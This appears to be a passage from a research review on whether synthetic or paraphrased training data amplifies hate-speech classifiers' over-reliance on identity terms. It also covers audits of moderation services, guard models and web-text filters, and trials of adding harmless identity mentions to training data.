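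Classifier filtering removes many of these errors, but it also discards most of the paraphrases labelled hateful. The table shows that the filter kept only about 5 to 12% of them, compared with nearly all of the harmless ones. In case (d) of the theoretical example, the filter strengthened the link by rejecting benign identity mentions. Here it mostly rejected supposedly hateful texts, probably because many were no longer hateful and others lacked the slurs that the gold-trained classifier had learned to recognise. A filter can therefore weaken or strengthen the link, depending on which clues the first classifier uses.

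### Why a stronger shortcut can raise the HateCheck score

Judging by the word lists, classifiers trained on unfiltered paraphrases should over-rely on neutral group names, yet they had the best HateCheck scores. The two findings are compatible because more than two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, and most of those attack a group by its neutral name, as in "I hate women". *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* notes that hateful posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus often use slurs instead.

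A classifier trained on those posts will tend to miss hate without slurs. A classifier would score 0.386 if it caught about 15% of HateCheck's hateful sentences and made no false alarms. Flagging every sentence would score 0.41. A classifier could therefore gain a lot by flagging more sentences with neutral group names, whether or not it correctly separated the hateful ones from the rest.

The improved score does not show how many harmless sentences the classifier flagged. A classifier could reach a macro-F1 of 0.665 by catching 51% of the hateful sentences and flagging no harmless ones, or by catching 80% and wrongly flagging 47% of the harmless ones. The second would be much worse for people who write about their own group.

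Casula and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may add useful variety in wording or may replace the shortcuts in the gold data with different ones. Accuracy on HateCheck's neutral and positive identity statements would help decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only the overall score. Casula's doctoral thesis, which includes this work, reports results for individual HateCheck tests only for the GPT-2 experiments.

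The same limitation applies to the study by Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli in which rewriting made tweets untraceable. The thesis reports the study's classification results as macro-F1 and F1 for the abusive class. Casula and colleagues cite the study as showing that models trained on synthetic data can match or beat those trained on gold data.

### Estimating false alarms on real posts

For held-out posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the published scores do allow an estimate of the false positive rate. Write M for macro-F1 and F_h for F1 on the hateful class. F1 on the harmless class is then

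F_n = 2M − F_h

For either class,

F1 = 2C / (2C + E)

where C is the number of posts in that class that the classifier got right and E is the total number of errors. The size of the test set and its share of hateful posts, assumed here to be the same as in the whole corpus, then determine both kinds of error.

With gold data alone, M was 0.811 and F_h was 0.718, so F_n was 0.904. On the test set of 3,524 posts, RoBERTa Large therefore caught about 643 of 905 hateful posts and flagged about 243 of 2,619 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 9%. These counts are approximate because the scores are averages over five runs.

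| Training data | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gold data alone | 71% | 9% |
| Unfiltered paraphrases alone | 81–86% | 20–24% |
| Filtered paraphrases alone | 71–75% | 10–12% |
| Gold data and unfiltered paraphrases | 74–75% | 11% |
| Gold data and filtered paraphrases | 73–74% | 10% |

These rates are relevant to benign identity mentions because almost every post in the corpus concerns an identity group; *A Target-Aware Analysis* counted only 48 that do not. Training only on unfiltered paraphrases more than doubled the estimated false positive rate. For the two smaller classifiers, the same calculation gives an increase from 9–10% to 22–31%.

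The increase was much smaller, however, when the training set kept the gold data, as it does in generation-based augmentation. RoBERTa Large rose from 9% to 11%, and the smaller classifiers from 9–10% to 12–13%. The original posts seem to have offset most of the generated text's effect.

The classifiers also caught more hate, so even the larger increase may only mean that they became stricter, not that they relied too much on group names. Wrongly labelled paraphrases could have made them stricter even if they gave group names no special weight. Some harmless posts about a group contain slurs or swear words but no neutral name. Comparing false positive rates on posts with and without a neutral name would separate general strictness from over-reliance on those names.

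### Naming the group in the prompt

*A Target-Aware Analysis* tested whether harmless synthetic texts about every identity group could counteract bias towards identity terms. Casula and Tonelli drew 1,000 posts from the same corpus and added up to 30,000 synthetic ones. In half of their set-ups, they told the generator which kind of identity to write about (gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion, disability or age) and requested equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each.

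They used four generators: OPT, T5 and an instruction-tuned version of each. They tested each generator both fine-tuned on the gold posts and prompted with three of them as examples, with and without the named group, for 16 set-ups. Casula and Tonelli added two versions of Llama 3.1 8B in 2025, bringing the total to 24. Every set-up used classifier filtering.

The main competing method was Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which makes small random edits to existing posts by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words. The next table gives F1 for the hateful class on held-out posts from the corpus, with the lowest and highest results among the 24 generation set-ups.

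| Posts about | No augmentation | Oversampling | EDA | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.630–0.682 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.707–0.768 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.500–0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.738–0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.461–0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.690–0.791 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.566–0.620 |

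EDA beat all the generation set-ups in every category except age. On posts about origin, plain repetition beat 22 of the 24 generation set-ups. A generator's ability to write new text about a group therefore seems to have added little to these scores.

The generated text was often poor. Two annotators checked 70 texts from each set-up. Excluding one set-up that produced nonsense, they found that generators told to write about a particular kind of identity did so in only 36 to 72% of cases. The texts could therefore be unbalanced across identities even when the requests were balanced. The filter could upset the balance further, but the results give only the total number of hateful texts it kept, with no breakdown by group.

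A good score didn't require realistic text either. T5 generated only nonsense when given three examples that named no group, yet the classifier trained on that output reached a macro-F1 of 0.798, almost equal to EDA's 0.799. Since nonsense cannot teach a classifier how people write about a group, a high score is weak evidence that the classifier has learned this.

The overall scores again permit a rough estimate of both error rates on the corpus.

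| Training data | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 59% | 8% |
| Oversampling | 60% | 8% |
| EDA | 80% | 15% |
| Generated text, 24 set-ups | 58–79% | 7–17% |

EDA's advantage thus came with about twice as many false positives. Most generation set-ups also raised the false positive rate, while oversampling left it almost unchanged. But in the 2023 experiment, oversampling accounted for much of the increase in errors on harmless sentences.

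Class balance may explain part of the difference. Oversampling kept the corpus's natural mix, in which about a quarter of posts were hateful, whereas half of the EDA posts were. But one OPT set-up had only about 500 hateful texts left after filtering, and its estimated false positive rate was still 13%. An oversampled set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts would have been a better control.

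### HateCheck scores by group

Casula and Tonelli reported F1 for the hateful class on HateCheck for each of the seven groups. The last column shows the best mixture of methods, half EDA and half text from an OPT model that they had fine-tuned and given a group to write about.

| Group | No augmentation | EDA | Generated text alone | EDA and OPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.142 | 0.400 | 0.109–0.297 | 0.458 |
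| Trans people | 0.101 | 0.485 | 0.057–0.240 | 0.526 |
| Gay people | 0.252 | 0.590 | 0.155–0.424 | 0.646 |
| Black people | 0.216 | 0.643 | 0.137–0.457 | 0.671 |
| Disabled people | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.082–0.276 | 0.533 |
| Muslims | 0.147 | 0.546 | 0.086–0.419 | 0.608 |
| Immigrants | 0.109 | 0.420 | 0.058–0.287 | 0.529 |

No generation set-up on its own matched EDA. The mixture scored higher than EDA for every group, but the improvement was statistically significant only for gay people, disabled people and immigrants. For women, the mixture scored 0.458 and EDA 0.400, but the standard deviation of the mixture's score over five runs was 0.12, about twice that difference.

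Naming the group usually raised F1 for the hateful class. For sentences about women, it did so in 11 of the 12 comparisons that used generated text alone. These gains don't show that naming the group reduced over-reliance on identity terms, because this F1 score combines missed hate with false alarms and, on HateCheck, gives far more weight to missed hate.

Suppose the sentences about women contain the same proportion of hate as HateCheck as a whole. A classifier that flagged none of the harmless sentences would need to catch 30% of the hateful ones to score 0.458. One that wrongly flagged a third of the harmless sentences would need to catch 34%, so a small increase in detection would offset a very large number of false alarms in the score.

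Flagging every sentence would give a score of about 0.81, higher than any in the table. The rise from 0.142 to 0.458 shows that the classifier caught much more hate against women, since its starting score corresponds to catching only 8 to 11% of it. The rise doesn't show whether the classifier's treatment of sentences such as "I love women" improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### Corpora balanced by design

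Other researchers built synthetic corpora in which each group appears equally often in toxic and benign text. An early example is ToxiGen, published in 2022 by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, who used hand-picked prompts to have GPT-3 write roughly equal numbers of subtly toxic and benign statements about each minority group. Classifiers fine-tuned on ToxiGen became better at detecting toxicity in text written by people. As with the HateCheck averages, better overall detection doesn't show whether a classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless statements about a group.

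*PersonaHate* extends the approach to 34 groups. Eight language models wrote favourable and hostile statements about each group in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. Six automatic judges (four language models and two moderation tools) then voted on each of the 791,283 usable texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four judges voted that it was, and only 13.9% met that threshold. The training set contains up to 1,000 hateful texts about each group and the same number of harmless ones, 67,452 in all.

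This gives a 1:1 ratio of harmless to hateful texts for every group, so the group a text is about does not predict its label. Individual words may still be unbalanced. If harmless texts use "gay people" and hateful ones use "gays", each expression still predicts a label. Counting the words in each class would show whether this happens.

The judges could also introduce their own bias. In a trial on 14,385 human-labelled posts, about a quarter of those the vote marked as hateful had non-hateful human labels. If the judges over-rely on identity terms, some benign identity mentions will enter the training set labelled as hateful, and balancing the counts will not reveal them. A check of 400 texts from the corpus was more encouraging. The vote matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of the texts, and on 276 of the 281 where all three agreed.

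Classifiers trained only on this synthetic data did fairly well on four outside test sets. DeBERTa-v3, a model with 184 million parameters, reached an average F1 of 77.5%, compared with 73.6% for OpenAI's moderation service and 81.1% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Its best result was 88.9%, on the one test set written by language models, and it scored between 70.9% and 78.8% on the three sets of human posts.

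Existing detectors also improved on average after further training on the corpus. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70.7% to 78.4%, and one version of Detoxify, a BERT-based toxicity classifier, rose from 71.1% to 75.4%. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on 13 hate speech datasets, rose from 78.5% to 79.0% on average but fell from 90.8% to 84.6% on the Davidson dataset.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier that handles one group badly should be trained on texts about that group or about all groups. They used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and 12 groups on which it had performed poorly. Average F1 was 28.1% without training, 55.6% after training on about 2,000 texts about the group being tested, and 79.9% after training on the full set covering all groups. For women, the three scores were 23.3%, 55.2% and 79.6%. The full set was more than 30 times larger, so this comparison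 doesn't separate the benefit of covering many groups from the benefit of more data.

An experiment with a fixed 10,000 texts does separate them. Extending the training set from 5 groups to 34, with a single generator, raised average F1 from 72.4% to 74.7% according to the paper's table, but its text gives 69.1% and 75.8%. Covering more groups therefore appears to help, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

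These results are F1 and accuracy scores, which don't measure errors on benign identity mentions separately. The balanced design is a good reason to expect fewer such errors, but the comparisons reported for the trained detectors don't test this.

### Which designs could detect amplification

The table compares the main experiments with the GPT-2 study, the only one of the four with separate published results for harmless identity statements.

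| | GPT-2 experiment (2023) | Paraphrase study (2024) | Target-aware study (2024–2025) | *PersonaHate* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | GPT-2 | Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral | OPT, T5 and instruction-tuned versions; Llama 3.1 | Eight models |
| Gold posts | 500 or 2,000 | 30,132 | 1,000 | None for classifiers trained from scratch |
| Balance of synthetic data | Equal classes | Labels copied from gold data, 26% hateful | Equal classes requested; equal groups in half of the set-ups | Equal classes within each group |
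| Filter | Gold-trained classifier | Results with and without one | Gold-trained classifier | Vote of six judges |
| Oversampling control | Yes | No | On the corpus, not in the HateCheck results | No |
| Main measure | Accuracy on each HateCheck test | Overall macro-F1 | F1 for the hateful class, by group | F1 and accuracy |
| Direct test of errors on harmless identity statements | Yes | No | No | No |

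The paraphrase study has the clearest evidence of amplification in the data, because its word lists show neutral names replacing slurs as signs of hate. Its evidence about the classifier is indirect, and the estimated increase in false alarms is small when the gold data stays in the training set. The target-aware study tests the most set-ups and partly controls for repetition, but a classifier could improve its HateCheck scores by flagging every mention of a group.

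*PersonaHate* poses a different problem, because a classifier trained from scratch on synthetic text has no gold-data baseline to show whether that text amplified its reliance on identity terms. The existing detectors that received further training can be compared with their earlier versions. Testing them on harmless identity statements before and after that training would show whether a balanced corpus strengthens or weakens this reliance.

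Such tests would need little or no new training, because every HateCheck sentence is already labeled by test and group, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus records which groups its harmless posts are about.

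## Audits of moderation systems and language models in use

In the experiments so far, researchers trained the classifiers themselves and could inspect the training data. Outside auditors of the systems that platforms use can usually only send text to a system and record its output. This is enough to show whether the system still relies too heavily on identity terms, but it seldom shows where that reliance came from.

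### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that websites use to moderate text, sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four datasets: Civil Comments (real comments released by Borkan and colleagues), HateXplain (short posts), SBIC, and ToxiGen (statements about minority groups written by GPT-3). Roughly half of the texts in each dataset were hateful or toxic. Each cell of the table shows the share of harmless texts that a service flagged, followed by the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

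| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google text moderation | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

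One figure is doubtful. OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that the service missed about 54% of the toxic statements, not 33%.

All five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts. Neutral group names probably account for only some of these false positives, because insults, swear words and slurs also contributed strongly to them. ToxiGen's harmless statements are closer to benign identity mentions. Google's service flagged 39% of them overall and far more for some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, and so at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective flagged almost none of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed three quarters of the toxic ones. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the toxic statements.

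Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms within sentences, using 34 pairs of terms that each matched a marginalised group with a dominant one. This gave them 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with terms for LGBTQ people. "Gay" had the largest reported effect, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino and Asian people had little effect, and sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

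The results of the swaps did not always match the error rates. Google's service made many errors on texts about Muslims, but swapping in terms for Muslims barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors.

Two researchers read 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral sentences in which only the group's name had pushed the score up accounted for 27% of the codes they assigned for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Another 9 to 35% were descriptive statements about a group. The remaining errors included slurs, dialect and counter-speech, and in 2 to 13% of cases the researchers thought the text was in fact hateful. Over-reliance on a neutral name was therefore a common cause of false positives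 in 2024, but only one of several.

### General language models and guard models

Some sites that used Perspective will probably turn to general language models. Perspective API does not directly help its users migrate, and Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that users of its Perspective plugin switch to one based on general language models.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared six general models with four guard models, which are language models trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Hu drew about 200 texts, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven test sets. One set was ToxiGen, with labels based on human ratings. The general models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag).

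| General model | ToxiGen: harmless statements flagged | ToxiGen: toxic statements missed | All seven sets: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 10% |

Llama flagged nearly everything and OLMo rarely flagged anything, so their results of 94% and 1% provide little evidence about identity terms. Llama's tendency to flag may partly reflect a bias toward the letter A. When Hu swapped the letters on another test set, which mixed unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, Llama's false positive rate fell from 97% to 33%.

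The results for Gemma and Mistral are more suggestive. Gemma flagged 33% of the harmless ToxiGen statements but only 7% of the harmless texts in ToxiChat, a set of dialogues. Mistral flagged 61% and 27%, respectively. But statements about groups differ from dialogues in many other ways, and Mistral flagged even more (65%) of the harmless texts in a set of user prompts that was not specifically about groups. The cause is also easy to misread. In one of Hu's examples, Llama and Mistral both flagged a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents. The sentence contains no identity term, so the topic or something else in the wording must have triggered the flags.

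The guard models made fewer false alarms on average, flagging between 4% and 19% of harmless texts across six test sets, compared with 33% for the general models. But two of the guard models missed many harmful texts.

| Guard model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |

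Hu does not report the guard models' results on ToxiGen separately, so these averages cannot show how often those models flag benign identity mentions. The six general models all date from before 2025. Hu added two newer OpenAI models for comparison. Across all seven sets, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% of harmless texts and GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10%. Hu does not give separate ToxiGen figures for these two models either.

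### Filters and guardrails on web text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on ordinary web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers take training data. Developers use the filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. The guardrails are guard models that check prompts and answers while a language model is in use. Test sets such as ToxiGen, by contrast, contain text collected or generated for testing.

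Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary. The other two are classifiers, HateBERT and Dolma's toxicity filter, which was trained on Jigsaw's data. The table leaves out the slur list and HateBERT, which flagged 6% or less for all four groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
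| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than those about cisgender people and men. The pattern did not hold for non-binary people. In the detailed results, MD-Judge flagged 23.8% of the sentences about them, a smaller share than for men, although the paper's summary reports an increase.

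These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and some of those sentences may deserve removal, so the percentages are not false positive rates. This selection also makes the groups hard to compare, because more than three quarters of the selected sentences about transgender people matched the sexual word list, compared with just under half of those about cisgender people. A guardrail that flags sexual content will therefore flag more of the sentences about transgender people, even if the word "transgender" has no effect on its decisions.

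The result for Central America raises the same problem in an extreme form. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned people from the region, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of those sentences also matched the sexual word list. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the differences as an erasure of marginalised groups, and text about these groups may well disappear from training data as a result. To show that the names themselves caused the differences, they would have to compare sentences with similar content.

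Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. This suggests that the guardrails removed much acceptable text. The figure isn't an error rate for web text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems classified them differently. The annotators also decided whether text belonged in a training set, whereas guardrails classify text by whether it is safe in a conversation.

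### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports a test that removes differences in wording. On September 24 and 25, 2026, four current language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) labeled each of the 3,728 HateCheck sentences as hateful or not and gave a short reason. Averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, each model was between 95% and 97% accurate.

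GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap may partly reflect differences in the test rather than over-reliance on identity terms. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, so the test was harder for some groups than for others.

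The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. They measured the excess error for a group g as

excess(g) = mean over templates of [ e(t, g) − mean of e(t, h) over the other six groups h ]

where e(t, g) is 1 if the model misjudges template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. A harmless template that the model flags only for Black people adds 1 to the sum for that group. One that it flags for all seven groups adds 0, because the wording must be the cause.

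With the wording fixed, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people shrank considerably, to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). That is only three or four extra errors on the 96 harmless templates. Four models and seven groups also make 28 such comparisons, and about one in 20 intervals of this kind will exclude zero by chance. The false positive gaps for other groups and models were mostly close to zero.

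Gaps in missed hate were more persistent. Three models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. All three intervals excluded zero. MiniMax's gap was 0.6 points and could be due to chance. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

The models' stated reasons fit this pattern. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 30 templates, it missed only the hate against women or did better on other groups. For 22 of these, it explained the missed version by denying that the sentence attacked a group or by calling the attack personal, but mentioned a protected group when explaining a correct version. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its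 decision, but they show that it gave different criteria for sentences that differed only in the group named.

The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not fall by a statistically significant amount in any model. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigration status, which was Hy4's stated reason for accepting some of the statements.

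The identity term still affects these models' decisions, but they give the word "women" too little weight, rather than too much, in sentences where it makes the statement hateful. Training a classifier to pay less attention to all group names could make this error worse.

The four models flagged harmless statements much less often than the models in the first HateCheck trials did. Even on counter-speech that quotes hate, where Perspective had mostly failed, MiniMax was right 84.4% of the time. All four models got 26 sentences wrong, but 24 of these were abuse aimed at individuals or at targets outside the protected groups, which HateCheck counts as non-hateful. For these four models on short English sentences, over-reliance on neutral group names appears to be a small problem.

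This conclusion may not extend to longer, messier posts. HateCheck has also been public for years, so its sentences could have been in the models' training data. All four models come from Chinese developers, and 96 harmless templates are too few to rule out modest gaps.

### Consequences for audits that do not control the wording

GLM's apparent bias came mostly from differences between the texts about each group. Such differences can distort any audit that compares error rates across groups, and they can also hide bias. If a test set's harmless texts about one group are mostly gentle and those about another are mostly angry, a system that relies too heavily on the first group's name may appear to treat the two groups equally.

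Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms while keeping the rest of each sentence the same, so their results are good evidence that "gay" raised toxicity scores in 2024. Their error rates by group are weaker evidence about the effect of group names, and Google's results for Muslims show that error rates and swap tests can disagree. Hu's figures for ToxiGen show that some models flag many harmless statements about groups, but not that they do so because of the group's name. The web-text audit is the hardest to interpret because both the content and the selection of sentences differed between groups.

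An audit that uses only fixed templates shared by all groups misses errors on reclaimed slurs. Black users who reclaim a slur lose their posts whether or not the classifier also over-relies on the word "Black". An auditor needs the text that people actually write about and within each group to find out who loses posts, and also needs counterfactual pairs to find out whether a neutral group name causes the loss. Even a score shift of 0.24 matters to a user only if it moves a post across the platform's threshold, so the auditor can't rely on score changes alone.

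### Training data and the cause of the errors

Even a perfectly controlled swap shows only that a system responds to a name. The cause could be skewed human data, biased labels, generated text or the way the developer trained the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective and concluded that outsiders could measure its biases but not explain them. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they had labelled the data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

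Perspective also changed without notice. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. An improvement between two audits could therefore come from new training data, a new model or a shift in the scores, and users could not rerun an earlier version to check. Researchers had also used Perspective's scores as training labels and then evaluated the resulting models against Perspective, so a model that inherited its errors would have scored well.

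With the service about to close, Hartmann and colleagues have released the scores it gave to 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare these scores with those of later classifiers on the same texts, but after December nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score a new counterfactual pair. OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because the company can replace the model without changing the name users call it by.

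In 2017, Jigsaw's early Perspective model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, before text from modern language models could have caused the error. Finding the same error in a system today is therefore not evidence that training on generated text has amplified it.

Some developers disclose that they train on synthetic data, and OpenAI used it partly to reduce identity bias. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World (2022)* reports that the company's moderation models reacted to certain demographic attributes because of biases in the training data. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The improvement is substantial, since this measure is 1 when every hateful text scores above every harmless one, but the measure doesn't separate harmless mentions of identity groups from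 other text. Adding noisy synthetic data made the models worse.

OpenAI's service later showed the least bias when Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms. It is unclear whether the curated examples were responsible, because the service may have changed in the meantime and the auditors had no version without those examples to compare it with. "Gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were still among the words that contributed most to its false positives.

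For ShieldGemma (2024), Google's developers expanded the training data with counterfactual examples, which keep the text similar but change the identity group. In Hu's comparison, the model had a low false positive rate, but it also missed half of the harmful texts, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The low rate could therefore reflect a general tendency to flag few texts just as well as a benefit from the counterfactual examples.

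LionGuard 2, a classifier that the Singapore government uses to check text in its own services, has unusually detailed documentation. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) lists 26,207 training texts, of which 20,333 are comments from local online forums. GPT-4o-mini wrote another 2,098 by turning forum comments into chatbot queries that were meant to be as safe or unsafe as the originals. A further 2,558 come from WildGuard's training set, which is 87% synthetic. If the texts taken from WildGuard have the same proportion, about one in six of LionGuard 2's training texts is synthetic.

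Language models also supplied the labels. Tan and colleagues had three models judge every text and kept only the texts on which all three agreed. They had selected the three models, out of six, whose judgments were closest to those of six human annotators. As with the judges in *PersonaHate*, a bias that all three models share would pass into the labels, even for texts written by people.

Tan and colleagues also tried adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil. On one Tamil test, F1 fell from 50.9% with Singapore English data alone to 23.1% with the translations, and the team left them out. They suspect that the translations lost some of the original toxicity or missed the context. Paraphrasing had caused a similar problem, turning hateful posts into harmless ones that were still labelled hateful.

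LionGuard 2's developers report performance for each language and warn that uneven amounts of data may disadvantage some language communities. Good results in a language would not show how the classifier scores comments containing "gay" or "Muslim" in that language. LionGuard 2 would be convenient for testing whether generated text affects errors on such comments, because its developers can retrain it in under two minutes. They could compare versions trained with the 2,098 rewritten comments, without them, and with oversampling as a control.

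## Trials of adding harmless examples about the same groups

If a training set has too few harmless mentions of a group, developers can add more. Dixon and colleagues tested this with text written by people. They started with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

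### Restoring the balance with Wikipedia articles

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the share of comments with each term that were toxic. The estimate assumes that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test set, and is rough because the published percentages are rounded.

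| Term | Toxic comments that contain it | All comments that contain it | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

For the most skewed terms, they added harmless text until the toxic share among texts with the term matched that of the whole dataset. If T toxic and B harmless comments contain a term, and π is the overall toxic share, the number of harmless texts needed is

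N = T (1 − π) / π − B

"Gay" appeared in roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments, so about 3,200 more harmless texts were needed to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the dataset's average. A skewed term needs more harmless mentions when toxic comments are rarer in the dataset. If half of the comments had been toxic, 100 more harmless texts would have been enough.

The researchers took 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles because talk pages could hardly supply that many. They assumed the texts were harmless, and raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. Because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length, the researchers balanced each term within each range of text lengths.

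They then trained the same neural network ten times on the original comments alone, ten times on those comments plus the added texts, and ten times on those comments plus 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles as a control. They tested it on 31,866 real comments and on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]".

| Training data | FPED | Same sum for false negatives | AUC, templates | AUC, real comments |
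|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random Wikipedia text | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With harmless text about the skewed terms | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

FPED fell by 29%, while AUC on real comments barely changed. Adding random Wikipedia text brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the identity terms in the added text, not from its volume or encyclopedic style.

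The differences for 51 terms cannot add up to more than 51, so the published values are presumably totals over all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the remedy and 10 or 11 points after it, so most of the inequality remained. One possible reason is that a classifier learns little from encyclopedia articles about how people mention their own identity in comments.

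### Terms missing from the list

A remedy based on a list doesn't help with terms the list leaves out. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a list of 15,123 entries on race and nationality, religion, gender and sexuality, including variants such as "trans folks". They repeated the Wikipedia experiment with comments from Civil Comments, using either the earlier list or their own to choose the added text. The longer list made both toxicity rates and the classifier's AUC more even across groups, but AUC was lower overall. Klu and Sethi show these results only in a chart, without exact values.

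A longer list also contains more words with other meanings. A text about black paint can't teach a classifier that comments about Black people are often harmless. When Klu and Sethi searched for their terms as strings of letters, they got 24,665 false matches for race and nationality. Matching whole words reduced these to 4,523. Keeping only matches that seemed to describe a person cut false matches to 2,764 but raised the number of missed mentions from about 30 to 586.

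Even this list omits disability and age, and it doesn't cover phrases that imply a group without naming it, such as "same-sex marriage".

### Equal classes and more false alarms

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used generated text in an early version of the same remedy, described in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*. They divided Civil Comments into four categories, by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity, and built a training set with 50,000 comments in each. To help fill the smaller categories, they wrote template sentences and used a small neural network to paraphrase them. In the new set, mentioning an identity no longer predicted the label.

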